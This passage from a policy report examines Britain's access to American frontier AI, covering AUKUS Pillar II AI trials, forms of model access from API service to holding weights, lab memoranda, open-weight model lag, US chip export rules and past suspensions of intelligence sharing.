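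Membership also left the main barriers in place. American law still reserved some contracts for American firms, and British companies needed individual export licences for defence goods until the AUKUS exemption began, seven years after Britain joined. The paper says the industrial base built the habits of cooperation that made AUKUS possible, but that AUKUS has largely superseded it in British planning. Defence firms with branches in all three countries still often cannot let their staff discuss sensitive work across borders, because the governments classify information differently.

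The paper also warns that Pentagon officials tend to become cautious again, so Britain could gradually lose the gains of AUKUS without anyone formally repealing them. The risk would be greater for an AI exemption, because officials would have to apply it again to each new model.

### The AI trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory directed the first joint AI trial at Upavon in Wiltshire on 28 April 2023. The three countries flew AI-equipped systems as a swarm that found and tracked military targets in real time, according to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. During the flights the teams retrained the models and exchanged them between nations.

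Retraining means adjusting a model's weights with new examples. A model that has learned to recognise tanks in a desert may miss them under trees, and if engineers can correct it during a mission, the aircraft does not have to return first. Exchanging models presumably meant sending the weights, so that a British aircraft could run an Australian model on its own computer. The announcement contains no figures on how many targets the swarm found or how well one country's model worked on another's aircraft, so the trial established little more than that the exchange was possible.

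For the next two years the partners mostly practised controlling one another's uncrewed systems. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. Nockels says the partners have also run a large British uncrewed submarine, Excalibur, in British waters from an operating centre in Australia.

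In July 2025, at the Talisman Sabre exercise in Australia, the partners installed jointly developed AI algorithms on an Australian P-8A, an aircraft that finds submarines by dropping floating listening devices called sonobuoys. The algorithms analysed sound from all three countries' buoys. The Australian Department of Defence says that this let crews locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. Nockels said only that the software helped crews to process large volumes of data and make decisions. Neither account includes measurements comparing crews with and without the software.

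At the same exercise, the partners used AI on aircraft, vehicles and vessels to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, with simulated strikes. Late in 2025, more than 200 military staff, scientists and company representatives tested about 30 systems off Australia's east coast. In March 2026, on Salisbury Plain, the three countries flew drones that sent sensor data to a shared command hub, which exchanged it between them in near real time. They tested subsea vehicles again in Hawaii that July.

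The partners have made progress since the Upavon demonstration in Wiltshire. They have now run an algorithm on a frontline aircraft using three navies' data, which is closer to practical use. But all of this happened in exercises, and the Australian department describes the work as testing and experimentation. It does not claim that any of the AI is in routine service.

### The first signature project

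On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will produce payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. A payload is whatever a vehicle carries to do its job, such as sensors, navigation equipment or weapons. According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country will first develop its own payloads, which the other two can fit to their vehicles, and delivery will start in 2027. The three will later develop and produce payloads together. Britain is contributing £150 million.

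The fact sheet does not mention AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* calls the payloads AI-enabled, and some probably will be, since a vehicle out of radio contact has to interpret its surroundings by itself. But the project is weak evidence that Washington shares AI, because the governments have promised interchangeable equipment and have not said what software will run on it.

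In the institute's commentary, Gerald Mako points out difficulties with any military AI that allies use together. The three countries certify autonomous systems differently, and developers may update the AI faster than any of them can check it. The partners may also hold different classified data, which could make systems that should behave alike behave differently.

Some of the most sensitive work on the flagship project may also need ordinary licences, because the excluded list covers know-how for designing and making certain parts used only in classified payloads or in secret methods of making an uncrewed submarine harder to detect. The ministers promised to narrow the list, but Washington had issued no amendment when Squire Patton Boggs published *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. Australia was meanwhile lobbying Congress to use the defence bill for 2027 to relax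 the exclusion for missile technology.

### Whether Pillar II has delivered

The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reports criticism that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem" and that its agenda, with eight areas of work, is too broad to produce the quick results governments intended. Some current and former officials have suggested narrowing it to a single mission for a time. The Centre itself says that Pillar II is making progress, and mentions the changes to export controls and the trials.

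Nockels said the charge that Pillar II has delivered nothing "could not be further from the truth". He said that much of the work is secret, and listed the trials he could discuss. His reply is reasonable, since governments are unlikely to publicise the best way to find a submarine, but outsiders have to take the secret work on trust.

As British defence secretary, John Healey could see the classified record. At the launch of the signature project he said, "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little", and added that this had now changed. He may have exaggerated, because he had a political reason to contrast his government with earlier ones. But if the secret work had been impressive, he would have had less reason to concede that AUKUS had delivered too little.

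The licence-free trade has produced more measurable results. Nockels said the exemption had covered over A$460 million of exports from Australia to Britain and the United States, and that Australian exporters had filed nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers. Much of this trade would probably have gone ahead under ordinary licences, so the figures are a better measure of the paperwork saved than of the new trade created. They do show that companies trust the exemption enough to use it.

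The development contracts are small by comparison. Two Australian firms won just over A$8 million between them in an electronic warfare competition. In a later competition on undersea systems, three Australian firms won just over A$6 million and four suppliers chosen by Britain shared £3 million. Nockels said Pillar II has few contracts of its own by design, because the three countries pay for the work through their normal defence budgets, where a branch of the armed forces already wants the result. That is a sensible way to avoid building things nobody uses, but it makes it hard to tell which equipment exists because of AUKUS.

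### The kind of AI the partners share

The models that the partners have exchanged each do a particular military job, such as tracking targets from the air or picking out a submarine's sound. They are presumably small, since they have to run on a drone or a patrol aircraft. Scientists and contractors in the three countries made them together for their own armed forces, so the governments could share them without negotiating with a company that sells the same model to millions of customers. At Upavon each country apparently received the model itself, which is more than a British customer gets from an American developer's API, but Britain had helped to make that model.

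Neither the published accounts of the trials nor the Studies Centre's suggestions for the next stage mention a commercial frontier model. The suggestions include fielding thousands of cheap autonomous machines, linking Pillar II to an American network that uses AI to combine battlefield data, and holding a competition on supplying forces under attack.

Pillar II might still be useful for adapting frontier models to military work. If the three countries fine-tuned a general-purpose model on their sonar recordings, the result might count as a defence article, and approved firms could then share it with each other under the State exemption. The countries would first need the original model's weights, and AUKUS does not oblige developers to supply them.

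## Forms of access, from priority service to holding the weights

Britain would have to negotiate for a model's weights. Lesser forms of access would be easier to get, but also easier to lose. The table ranks eight forms of access by how much Britain would have left after an American refusal, starting with the least.

| Form of access | Who could stop it, and how fast | What Britain would keep | Security Britain must provide | Example |
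|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API service | Developer or Washington, almost at once | Past answers | Normal account checks | Redbox, a civil service assistant |
| Promise of parity with American users | Developer or Washington, almost at once | Past answers and grounds for complaint | Vetting as strict as for Americans | None for commercial models |
| Pre-release testing | Developer or Washington, before any new model | Test results and experienced testers | Protection of developers' secrets | AISI |
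| Vetted programme | Developer or Washington, almost at once | Repaired software and a list of known flaws | Whatever the developer requires of each member | BT in Project Glasswing |
| Reserved capacity in British data centres | American operator, on Washington's orders, within days | Buildings and chips, if Britain owns them | Guarded sites | Australia's planned Top Secret cloud is close |
| Weights held by a third party | Washington, by blocking the deposit or the release | The last model deposited, if the holder releases it | A secure store and somewhere to run the model | Common for ordinary software, none known for a frontier model |
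| Weights on isolated government systems | Washington could stop updates at once, but would need British help to remove the copy | A working model that slowly goes out of date | Cleared staff, guarded sites and logs | American agencies only |
| Joint development | Any partner, over months | Staff who can improve a model, and the weights if Britain has a copy | Protection of training methods as well as weights | Small military models under Pillar II |

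A form near the top of the table may still be the most useful in normal times, because an API can serve a whole economy while an isolated government system serves a limited number of cleared officials.

### Services that Britain uses but does not hold

Redbox summarises and redrafts documents for civil servants, who in 2025 could choose between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models when using it, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. That choice would not help if Washington gave all three companies the same order. Another tool, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations in minutes, a job that would take officials weeks, according to *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Anthropic announced that the government has also chosen it to help build an assistant for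 the GOV.UK website, which will start by helping people find work. If Anthropic had to withdraw, the government would have to fit and test another model before the public could rely on the assistant.

A promise of parity would improve the terms of such a service, but the model would still run on the developer's machines. The promise would also have to specify which Americans British users would be compared with. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, the 11 partners listed in Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* were all American, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. British banks were still waiting for access, but most American banks had none either, so a British bank could have claimed a breach of parity only if the agreement compared it with the largest American banks.

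Parity would also not have helped in June, when Anthropic switched off the two restricted models for everyone, leaving both British and American customers without access for a time. Britain would need a separate promise that a service would continue, or at least that the developer would give notice before ending it.

Vetted programmes have more lasting benefits because members can repair their software while they have access. By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said checking and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them. A member that lost access after a few weeks might therefore still have months of useful repairs to make, but it would miss the flaws that a later model could find.

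Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Britain has about 70 million people, so a water company or hospital group that served only Britain would fall short. Anthropic does not seem to have applied that figure strictly, because BT confirmed on 9 June that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). Unnamed sources said the Five Eyes and NATO would get access, according to a headline relayed in Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026), but Anthropic's announcement did not name any new members.

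Even the expanded programme covers only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic expects to need the most advanced cyber tools. The company wanted to release models like Mythos generally, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse.

Testing access leaves Britain with AISI's findings and the experience of its staff. Britain can still use these to warn companies about a model already in use, but it learns little from them about the next one. Since October, developers have been free to share unreleased models with AISI, as The Straits Times reported, but they don't have to.

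### What the laboratories have promised Britain

Britain has a published memorandum with each of the three leading developers. Merchant says the companies committed to deploying AI within government, which is a generous reading of the texts.

The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025). Under it, the government and Anthropic are to explore how AI could improve online public services, and to continue research with AISI. They also "intend to deepen" their partnership in other areas, including the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic does not promise to supply any model.

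DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is broader but just as loose. OpenAI agreed to help identify uses for its models in government and business, and possible ways to build the infrastructure Britain wants. The memorandum introduces nearly all the specific activities with "may". These include work on justice and defence, a role in the zones Britain has set aside for data centres, and a new programme for sharing technical information.

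The most definite promises are in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which Google and the government agreed in December. British scientists "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's AI models for science, such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. AISI gets "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company also signed a separate memorandum with AISI on safety and security research. For everyday government use, Google promised only to "explore" offering departments a version of its Gemini models.

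Google's promises have limits too. The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it will expire around the end of 2028. It does not define "priority", which could mean access before everyone else or only before the general public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, but its terms bind Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They contain no terms on price, on notice before a service ends, or on what would happen if the US government objected. Google DeepMind also promised to support the Technology Prosperity Deal, and the aims in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain include exporting AI models. But the US government was able to suspend that deal.

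The government could get binding terms by writing them into the contracts under which it buys AI. For example, a department could require six months' notice before a supplier withdrew a model for commercial reasons, and claim damages if it got none. This would be a small burden for a developer. But suppliers' contracts usually excuse them when their own government forbids them to perform, so these terms would not protect Britain if the US government ordered a supplier to cut off access.

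### Models running in Britain

An American provider could reserve chips in a British data centre for British customers. This would help when demand for AI exceeded supply, because the provider could not give those chips to someone else without breaking its contract. It would do little against an American order to cut off access, for the reason Merchant gives about Australia's Top Secret cloud. The operator's staff could delete the model before they left. Ownership matters more than location, because if Britain owned the building and the chips, it could still run open-weight models on them.

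Some developers have already let closed models run on networks cut off from the internet. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. This suggests that the obstacle to putting a closed model on a British government system is permission more than engineering. Britain may also soon have a suitable system, since the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract in September 2025 for a cloud isolated from the public internet.

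Nobody in America could remotely switch off a model running on an isolated system. The supplier could still build in a licence that expired unless renewed, or refuse to send engineers when the system failed. Britain would therefore want a licence with no end date, the right to keep running the model if the agreement ended, spare parts, and British operators who could manage without the supplier. If Washington demanded the copy back, Britain could refuse, since it would have the machine, but it could then hardly expect another model.

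A third party could also hold the weights in escrow. Companies that depend on specialised software often use this arrangement. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Escrow for a frontier model would need to cover the weights and the software for running them, and Britain would need enough chips in reserve.

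Escrow would work well if a developer failed, which Woodward and Rogoyski worry about, but badly if Washington refused access, because the agent would then have to release the weights over American objections. An American agent would obey its government. Washington would probably treat a deposit with a British or Swiss agent as an export, and could block it. An American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped, would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights. Britain would also need to rehearse a release regularly, since a model that nobody had run on British machines might not work in an emergency. Escrow therefore ranks below a copy that British staff already use.

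Of these forms of access, only joint development would leave Britain with people who know how the model was made. They could continue training it or help to build another. The value of this would depend on where the work took place. In Belfield's joint project, the computing clusters would be in the United States, and some members might get only an API. If Washington then excluded Britain, British researchers would come home with their knowledge but without a model. To avoid this, Britain would need a right to its own copy from the beginning.

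### How long a copy stays useful

If the supply of new closed models stopped, Britain could estimate how long a copy it already held would be worth having by estimating when it could download an equally good model for free.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its previous estimate. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This standard is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of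 them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Suppose Google had installed Gemini 3 Pro on a British government system when it released the model on 18 November 2025, and the US government had stopped all further supply that day. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.5. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. After five months, the British copy would have been hardly better than a free model and about six points behind the best closed one.

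The scores give a second estimate of how long open-weight models need to match a frozen copy. The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models averaged eight points, and the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If open-weight models improve at the same speed, they need 8 ÷ 14 of a year, or about seven months.

For cyber security, where being behind matters most, the estimates are similar:

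- AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, trailed closed models by four to seven months. It matched Anthropic's model from February on short tasks and the one from November on long simulated attacks.
- CAISI, the American testing centre, also put GLM-5.2 level with the February model on cyber tasks. For overall ability, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to an OpenAI model from December, six months older.
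- In October, a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models probably lag closed ones by more than the four months Epoch AI estimates. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to do well on public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, the lag is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post acknowledges that running open-weight models through outside services may have made them look worse than they are. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers do not always release their best models, so nobody can measure the lag behind those.

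A frozen copy would therefore keep a shrinking advantage through a refusal of perhaps four to eight months. That is many times longer than the cut-off in June, but the copy would not protect Britain's cyber defences in a dispute that lasted two years.

This calculation assumes that someone keeps releasing strong open-weight models and that Britain is willing to use them, and neither is certain. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), although by October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Britain has good reason to keep those off sensitive systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, scored 140.8 in Epoch AI's May data, a level that closed models had passed by December 2024. If Britain would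 accept only models like that as an alternative, a frozen copy could stay ahead for well over a year, though newer American releases may have narrowed the gap.

Regular updates would help Britain have a recent copy if it is refused further access. If free models lag the frontier by seven months and Britain receives new weights every three months, its copy will be at most three months old when the refusal begins and will stay ahead of free models for another four to seven months. If the weights arrive once a year, the copy could already be worse than a free model. Britain should therefore ask for each new model within a few weeks of its release, and for the right to keep using it after the agreement ends.

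A longer refusal would stop any scheduled updates, so Britain could get through it only by improving the model itself. It would need permission to continue the training, the developer's training software, a version of the model from before its final tuning, and staff who had practised with it. Even a team as capable as Thomson Reuters' would fall behind American developers with far more chips. Developers would also resist, because they would be handing over the model and much of what they know about making models.

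### The security objection to exporting weights

Developers have a strong reason to refuse to hand over even a plain copy of the weights. When customers use an API, the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and if the weights are stolen even once, nobody can recall the stolen copy.

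Recent open-weight models give some idea of the danger. AISI warned that users can easily bypass these models' safeguards because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber attacks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A thief who stole a stronger closed model could probably do more.

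Supporters of exporting weights can reply that installing a model on a guarded government system is very different from publishing it. Britain already protects American nuclear and intelligence secrets, and few people would need access to the weights. The developers' own systems may also be easier to break into than the British one, since Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, doubts that their defences could keep out a determined state. But if he is right, an American official could just as reasonably conclude that nobody should make more copies until security improves.

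A developer could reduce the risk from theft by encrypting the weights so that they ran only on particular chips in a particular building, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. However, whoever holds the keys can stop the model from running. If the keys stayed in America, Washington would regain the power to shut off the model, which Britain was trying to remove. To prevent that, British officials would need to hold the keys, and Washington would have to trust them to keep the keys safe.

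A delay would make the export easier to accept. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once they do, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos from a British government system. Britain would also gain less from having Mythos, because free models would have nearly caught up, but it would still have an American model that it could trust on sensitive networks and keep running even if it were refused further access.

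## Compute and Britain's Tier 1 status under the 2025 chip export rule

A British copy of a model would need chips to run on. In January 2025 the United States put Britain in Tier 1, the group of countries that could buy advanced American chips almost without restriction. Britain has probably never had a more generous written rule on AI supply from the United States. Four months later, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

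### How the rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes its export rules, issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. The stated aim, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was to protect American security while making exports easier to places that raised no concerns. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but BIS would waive or relax the requirement depending on where the buyer was based. The regulations in BIS (2025) sorted countries into three groups:

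- Eighteen allies and partners, which became known as Tier 1, could import chips without a limit. They were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could import chips up to a cap.

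All the Five Eyes countries were in Tier 1, but so were Ireland and Taiwan, which belong to neither Five Eyes nor NATO. Poland, a NATO member, was in the capped group. Britain's intelligence partnership with the United States may have helped it, but alliance membership clearly did not determine a country's tier. Tier 1 did include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies the United States needs to make chips.

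A British company could import chips without a licence after signing one certificate promising not to pass them to companies based outside Tier 1, or rent them to such companies for training frontier models, unless BIS agreed. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the waiver depended on where the buyer had its headquarters as well as where the chips went. An Emirati company building a data centre in Britain would therefore have needed a licence.

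### A British cloud company and a Polish one

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 16,000 TPP, going by a conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose that a British cloud company and a Polish one each wanted to own 100,000 H100s. These are the limits they would have faced:

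| | British company | Polish company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at home without a licence | No limit | About 1,700 a year |
| Chips at home as an approved operator | No approval needed | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to more than 300,000 in 2027 |
| Chips in the other company's country | Up to 7,000 as an approved operator | Licence needed beyond the 1,700 |
| Training frontier models at home | Allowed | Only with American permission |

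The British company could have put all 100,000 chips in Britain or spread them across Tier 1. To build at scale elsewhere, it could have applied for "universal" approval as a data-centre operator, which would have let it keep up to 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, and up to 7% in any one country there. With 100,000 chips, that is 25,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 7,000 of them in a country such as Poland, so it would have needed sites in at least four capped countries to use its full allowance.

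The Polish company could have applied for approval to operate in Poland, with a limit that would have passed 100,000 chips early in 2026. Approval would have required it to meet American security standards, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year. Without approval it would have needed ordinary licences, which BIS would normally have granted only until Poland as a whole had received about 49,000 chips between 2025 and 2027. Poland could have doubled this limit by giving Washington formal assurances.

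The limits on countries outside Tier 1 were loose enough for most commercial uses. A Polish company could have bought 1,700 chips a year without a licence, more than four times as many as Thomson Reuters used to adapt its open-weight models. But Leicht's plan for a frontier project needs at least 3 million advanced chips, and only Tier 1 countries could have imported that many under the rule.

For the capped countries, the rule came close to the restraint bargain that some people suggest for Britain. An approved Polish operator could have had hundreds of thousands of American chips as long as it did not train frontier models on them in Poland. It could still have fine-tuned such a model, using up to a quarter of the computation used in the original training. Britain got chips without any such condition, so it would have gained nothing by offering restraint in return.

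Britain also buys much of its computing from American cloud companies, which the rule would also have limited. An American company with universal approval would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, leaving its data centres in Britain and every other country to share the rest.

### The control on model weights

BIS also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers could still publish their weights, and BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

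The rule would have required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, but it would have exempted companies based in Tier 1 countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licences for companies based anywhere else. A British escrow agent could therefore have held American weights without a licence, while a Swiss one would probably have been refused one.

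The security conditions suggest what Washington might require before letting Britain hold weights now. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how much data could leave through any connection, so that nobody could slowly copy the model out. It also had to vet staff and guard the building around the clock. Independent assessors had to check the site every year against standards based on those for American government systems. GCHQ could presumably meet these conditions, but many British companies would find them expensive.

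The control also applied to models made outside the United States, so Britain would not have avoided it by building its own. If a British developer had trained a frontier model in Britain on Nvidia chips, American export law would have covered the model's weights. The developer could have sent them to a Canadian bank with a secure facility, but would normally have needed American permission to send them to an Indian one.

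BIS did not restrict API access. In its conditions for approved operators, it noted that they could offer API access to models and rent out chips for inference, and it undertook to prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. This gave the operators' foreign customers a limited form of parity with American ones. The June 2026 directive applied only to foreigners, which that condition had ruled out.

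### A privilege without an agreement

The regulations list the Tier 1 countries, and Britain did not negotiate its place there in a bargain with the United States. They set no test for staying on the list, require nothing of the British government, and contain no procedure for a country to challenge its removal. British companies made promises in their certificates, but they made them to the US government. BIS could have removed Britain by amending the regulations, as it can amend any other export rule.

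Some capped countries would have had a more formal relationship with Washington, since they could give assurances in exchange for a higher limit. Either government could withdraw from the arrangement, and BIS could then revoke the approvals that depended on it, but those countries would have had a document to cite if they thought Washington had treated them unfairly.

### The end of the rule

BIS had delayed compliance until 15 May 2025 so that companies could study and comment on the rule. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule. It claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The chip industry and some American partners and allies had complained about the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement.

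The old rule formally stayed in the regulations for the 18 months it took to replace it. When Commerce issued the June 2026 directive, the regulations still listed Britain among the countries whose companies could receive controlled weights without a licence. The listing did not help, because Commerce had stopped applying those provisions and had used other powers.

BIS published the new rule on 19 November 2026, and BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the rule formalises the rescission. The rule removed the country caps, the Tier 1 waiver and the control on weights. The worldwide reach of BIS's rule on foreign-made chips matters more for British access than these changes, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept it. An advanced chip made in Taiwan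 with American technology is therefore subject to American export law even when it goes straight to Britain.

### What governs chips for Britain now

A British company can generally buy advanced American chips for use in Britain without a licence. Before November, exporters needed one for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted to unauthorised users. Britain is on neither list. Exports to the United Arab Emirates, whose data-centre deals Chatham House presented as a model, still need licences, except for companies that Washington has approved in advance.

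Some restrictions apply in Britain all the same, mostly because of China:

- A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS restated this in May, so it covers the British branch of a Chinese company.
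- Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies, or those of other embargoed countries, the use of more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, counted across linked sites. A supplier whose customer refuses to provide information about its own customers is presumed to know, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
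- Foundries need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the company that designed them. Designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). British designers should be able to, but a British rival to Nvidia would still have to fit within an American scheme.

The restriction on data centres applies after the chips have arrived, even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. A British operator that had bought H100s for British hospitals would need American permission to start renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Operators that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or face restrictions on future purchases. BIS exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

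As with the June directive, BIS's power to do this is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. A promise about chips, like one about models, would therefore have to bind more than the Commerce Department. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

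### American buyers first

A separate rule of January 2026 gives American customers priority, but only over China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows some chip sales to China, but only if they do not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Shipments of any product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the amount of that product sold for use in the United States.

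These conditions do not restrict sales to Britain, but they do not protect British buyers either. A sale to China that delayed a British order but not an American one could still meet both conditions. If Washington applied the same test to exports in general, British companies would have to wait behind American ones whenever chips were scarce. Access parity would need to cover chip supply too, because equal access to models is worth less to a country that has to wait for the chips to run them.

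### How much Britain lost

Britain lost very little in practice when the 2025 rule was removed. Its companies could generally buy American chips without a licence before the rule, and they can now. The licence requirement that Tier 1 would have spared them never took effect. The removal also did away with the 50% limit on American cloud companies and with American control over the weights of a future British frontier model.

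Britain did lose an advantage over other countries. Companies in the capped countries can now buy as many chips as they can afford unless their country is on the licence list, so they compete with British buyers for the same supply. Britain also lost its written permission to receive controlled model weights, which might have been useful if an American developer had agreed to send them.

The episode is therefore weaker evidence against Washington than the four months suggest. Nobody in the Trump administration appears to have decided to take something away from Britain. The administration dropped a rule that mainly restricted other countries, and Britain lost an exemption that no agreement guaranteed.

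The episode shows why an exemption that rests only on regulation is a poor basis for planning. Biden's officials issued the Tier 1 list with about a week left in office, and their successors could abandon it without asking Congress or Britain. The AUKUS exemption for defence trade, which Congress had ordered by law, survived the change of administration. This is only one comparison, and defence trade is less contentious than AI chips, but it suggests that Britain should want any promise about compute written into an American statute.

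BIS can also change its rules quickly. In January 2025 it gave companies four months to prepare. In November 2026 it released a rule on a Monday that took effect that Thursday, with some relief for shipments already in transit. That rule put Singapore, a close American partner, on the licence list. BIS could do the same to Britain if it decided that British data centres were letting too many chips reach China.

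Washington might also use chips to pressure Britain on other issues. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a growing use of export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists a threat to put licence conditions on advanced chips among the expected American responses to a joint AI effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Britain would face the same risk if it joined an allied frontier project.

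Brookings recommends that such countries stockpile chips, and Britain could buy them now without a licence. The chips would still be subject to American law, so an operator that broke American conditions during a dispute could find it hard to buy replacements.

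## American suspensions and threats to suspend intelligence sharing

The United States has sometimes stopped sharing intelligence with an ally, or threatened to, because of a dispute about something else. An agreement on frontier AI would face the same risk, and intelligence sharing has a much longer history by which to judge it. The table lists eight cases. Some rest on press reports, and American officials have denied some of those reports.

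| Date and partner | What Washington withheld or threatened to withhold | Cause | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, Britain | Part of the supply from the NSA and CIA | Britain consulted its European partners first | Temporary, exact length unclear | Cooperation resumed |
| 1985, New Zealand | Much American intelligence | New Zealand refused a warship that might carry nuclear weapons | Up to 24 years | New Zealand kept its ban and regained full access |
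| 1994, Britain (reported) | Unspecified intelligence | Policy on Bosnia | Temporary | Not known |
| 2008–2010, Britain | Threat to reconsider sharing | A court case about the torture of a detainee | About 18 months | The court published the material, and Parliament later changed the law |
| February 2025, Canada (reported) | Talk of removal from Five Eyes | Hostile relations with the new administration | No cut | An official denied it, and Canada stayed |
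| March 2025, Ukraine | At least some intelligence, and weapons | Pressure to negotiate with Russia | About a week | Ukraine agreed to talks |
| July 2025, all partners (reported) | Intelligence on the Ukraine peace negotiations | No public dispute | Not known | Not known |
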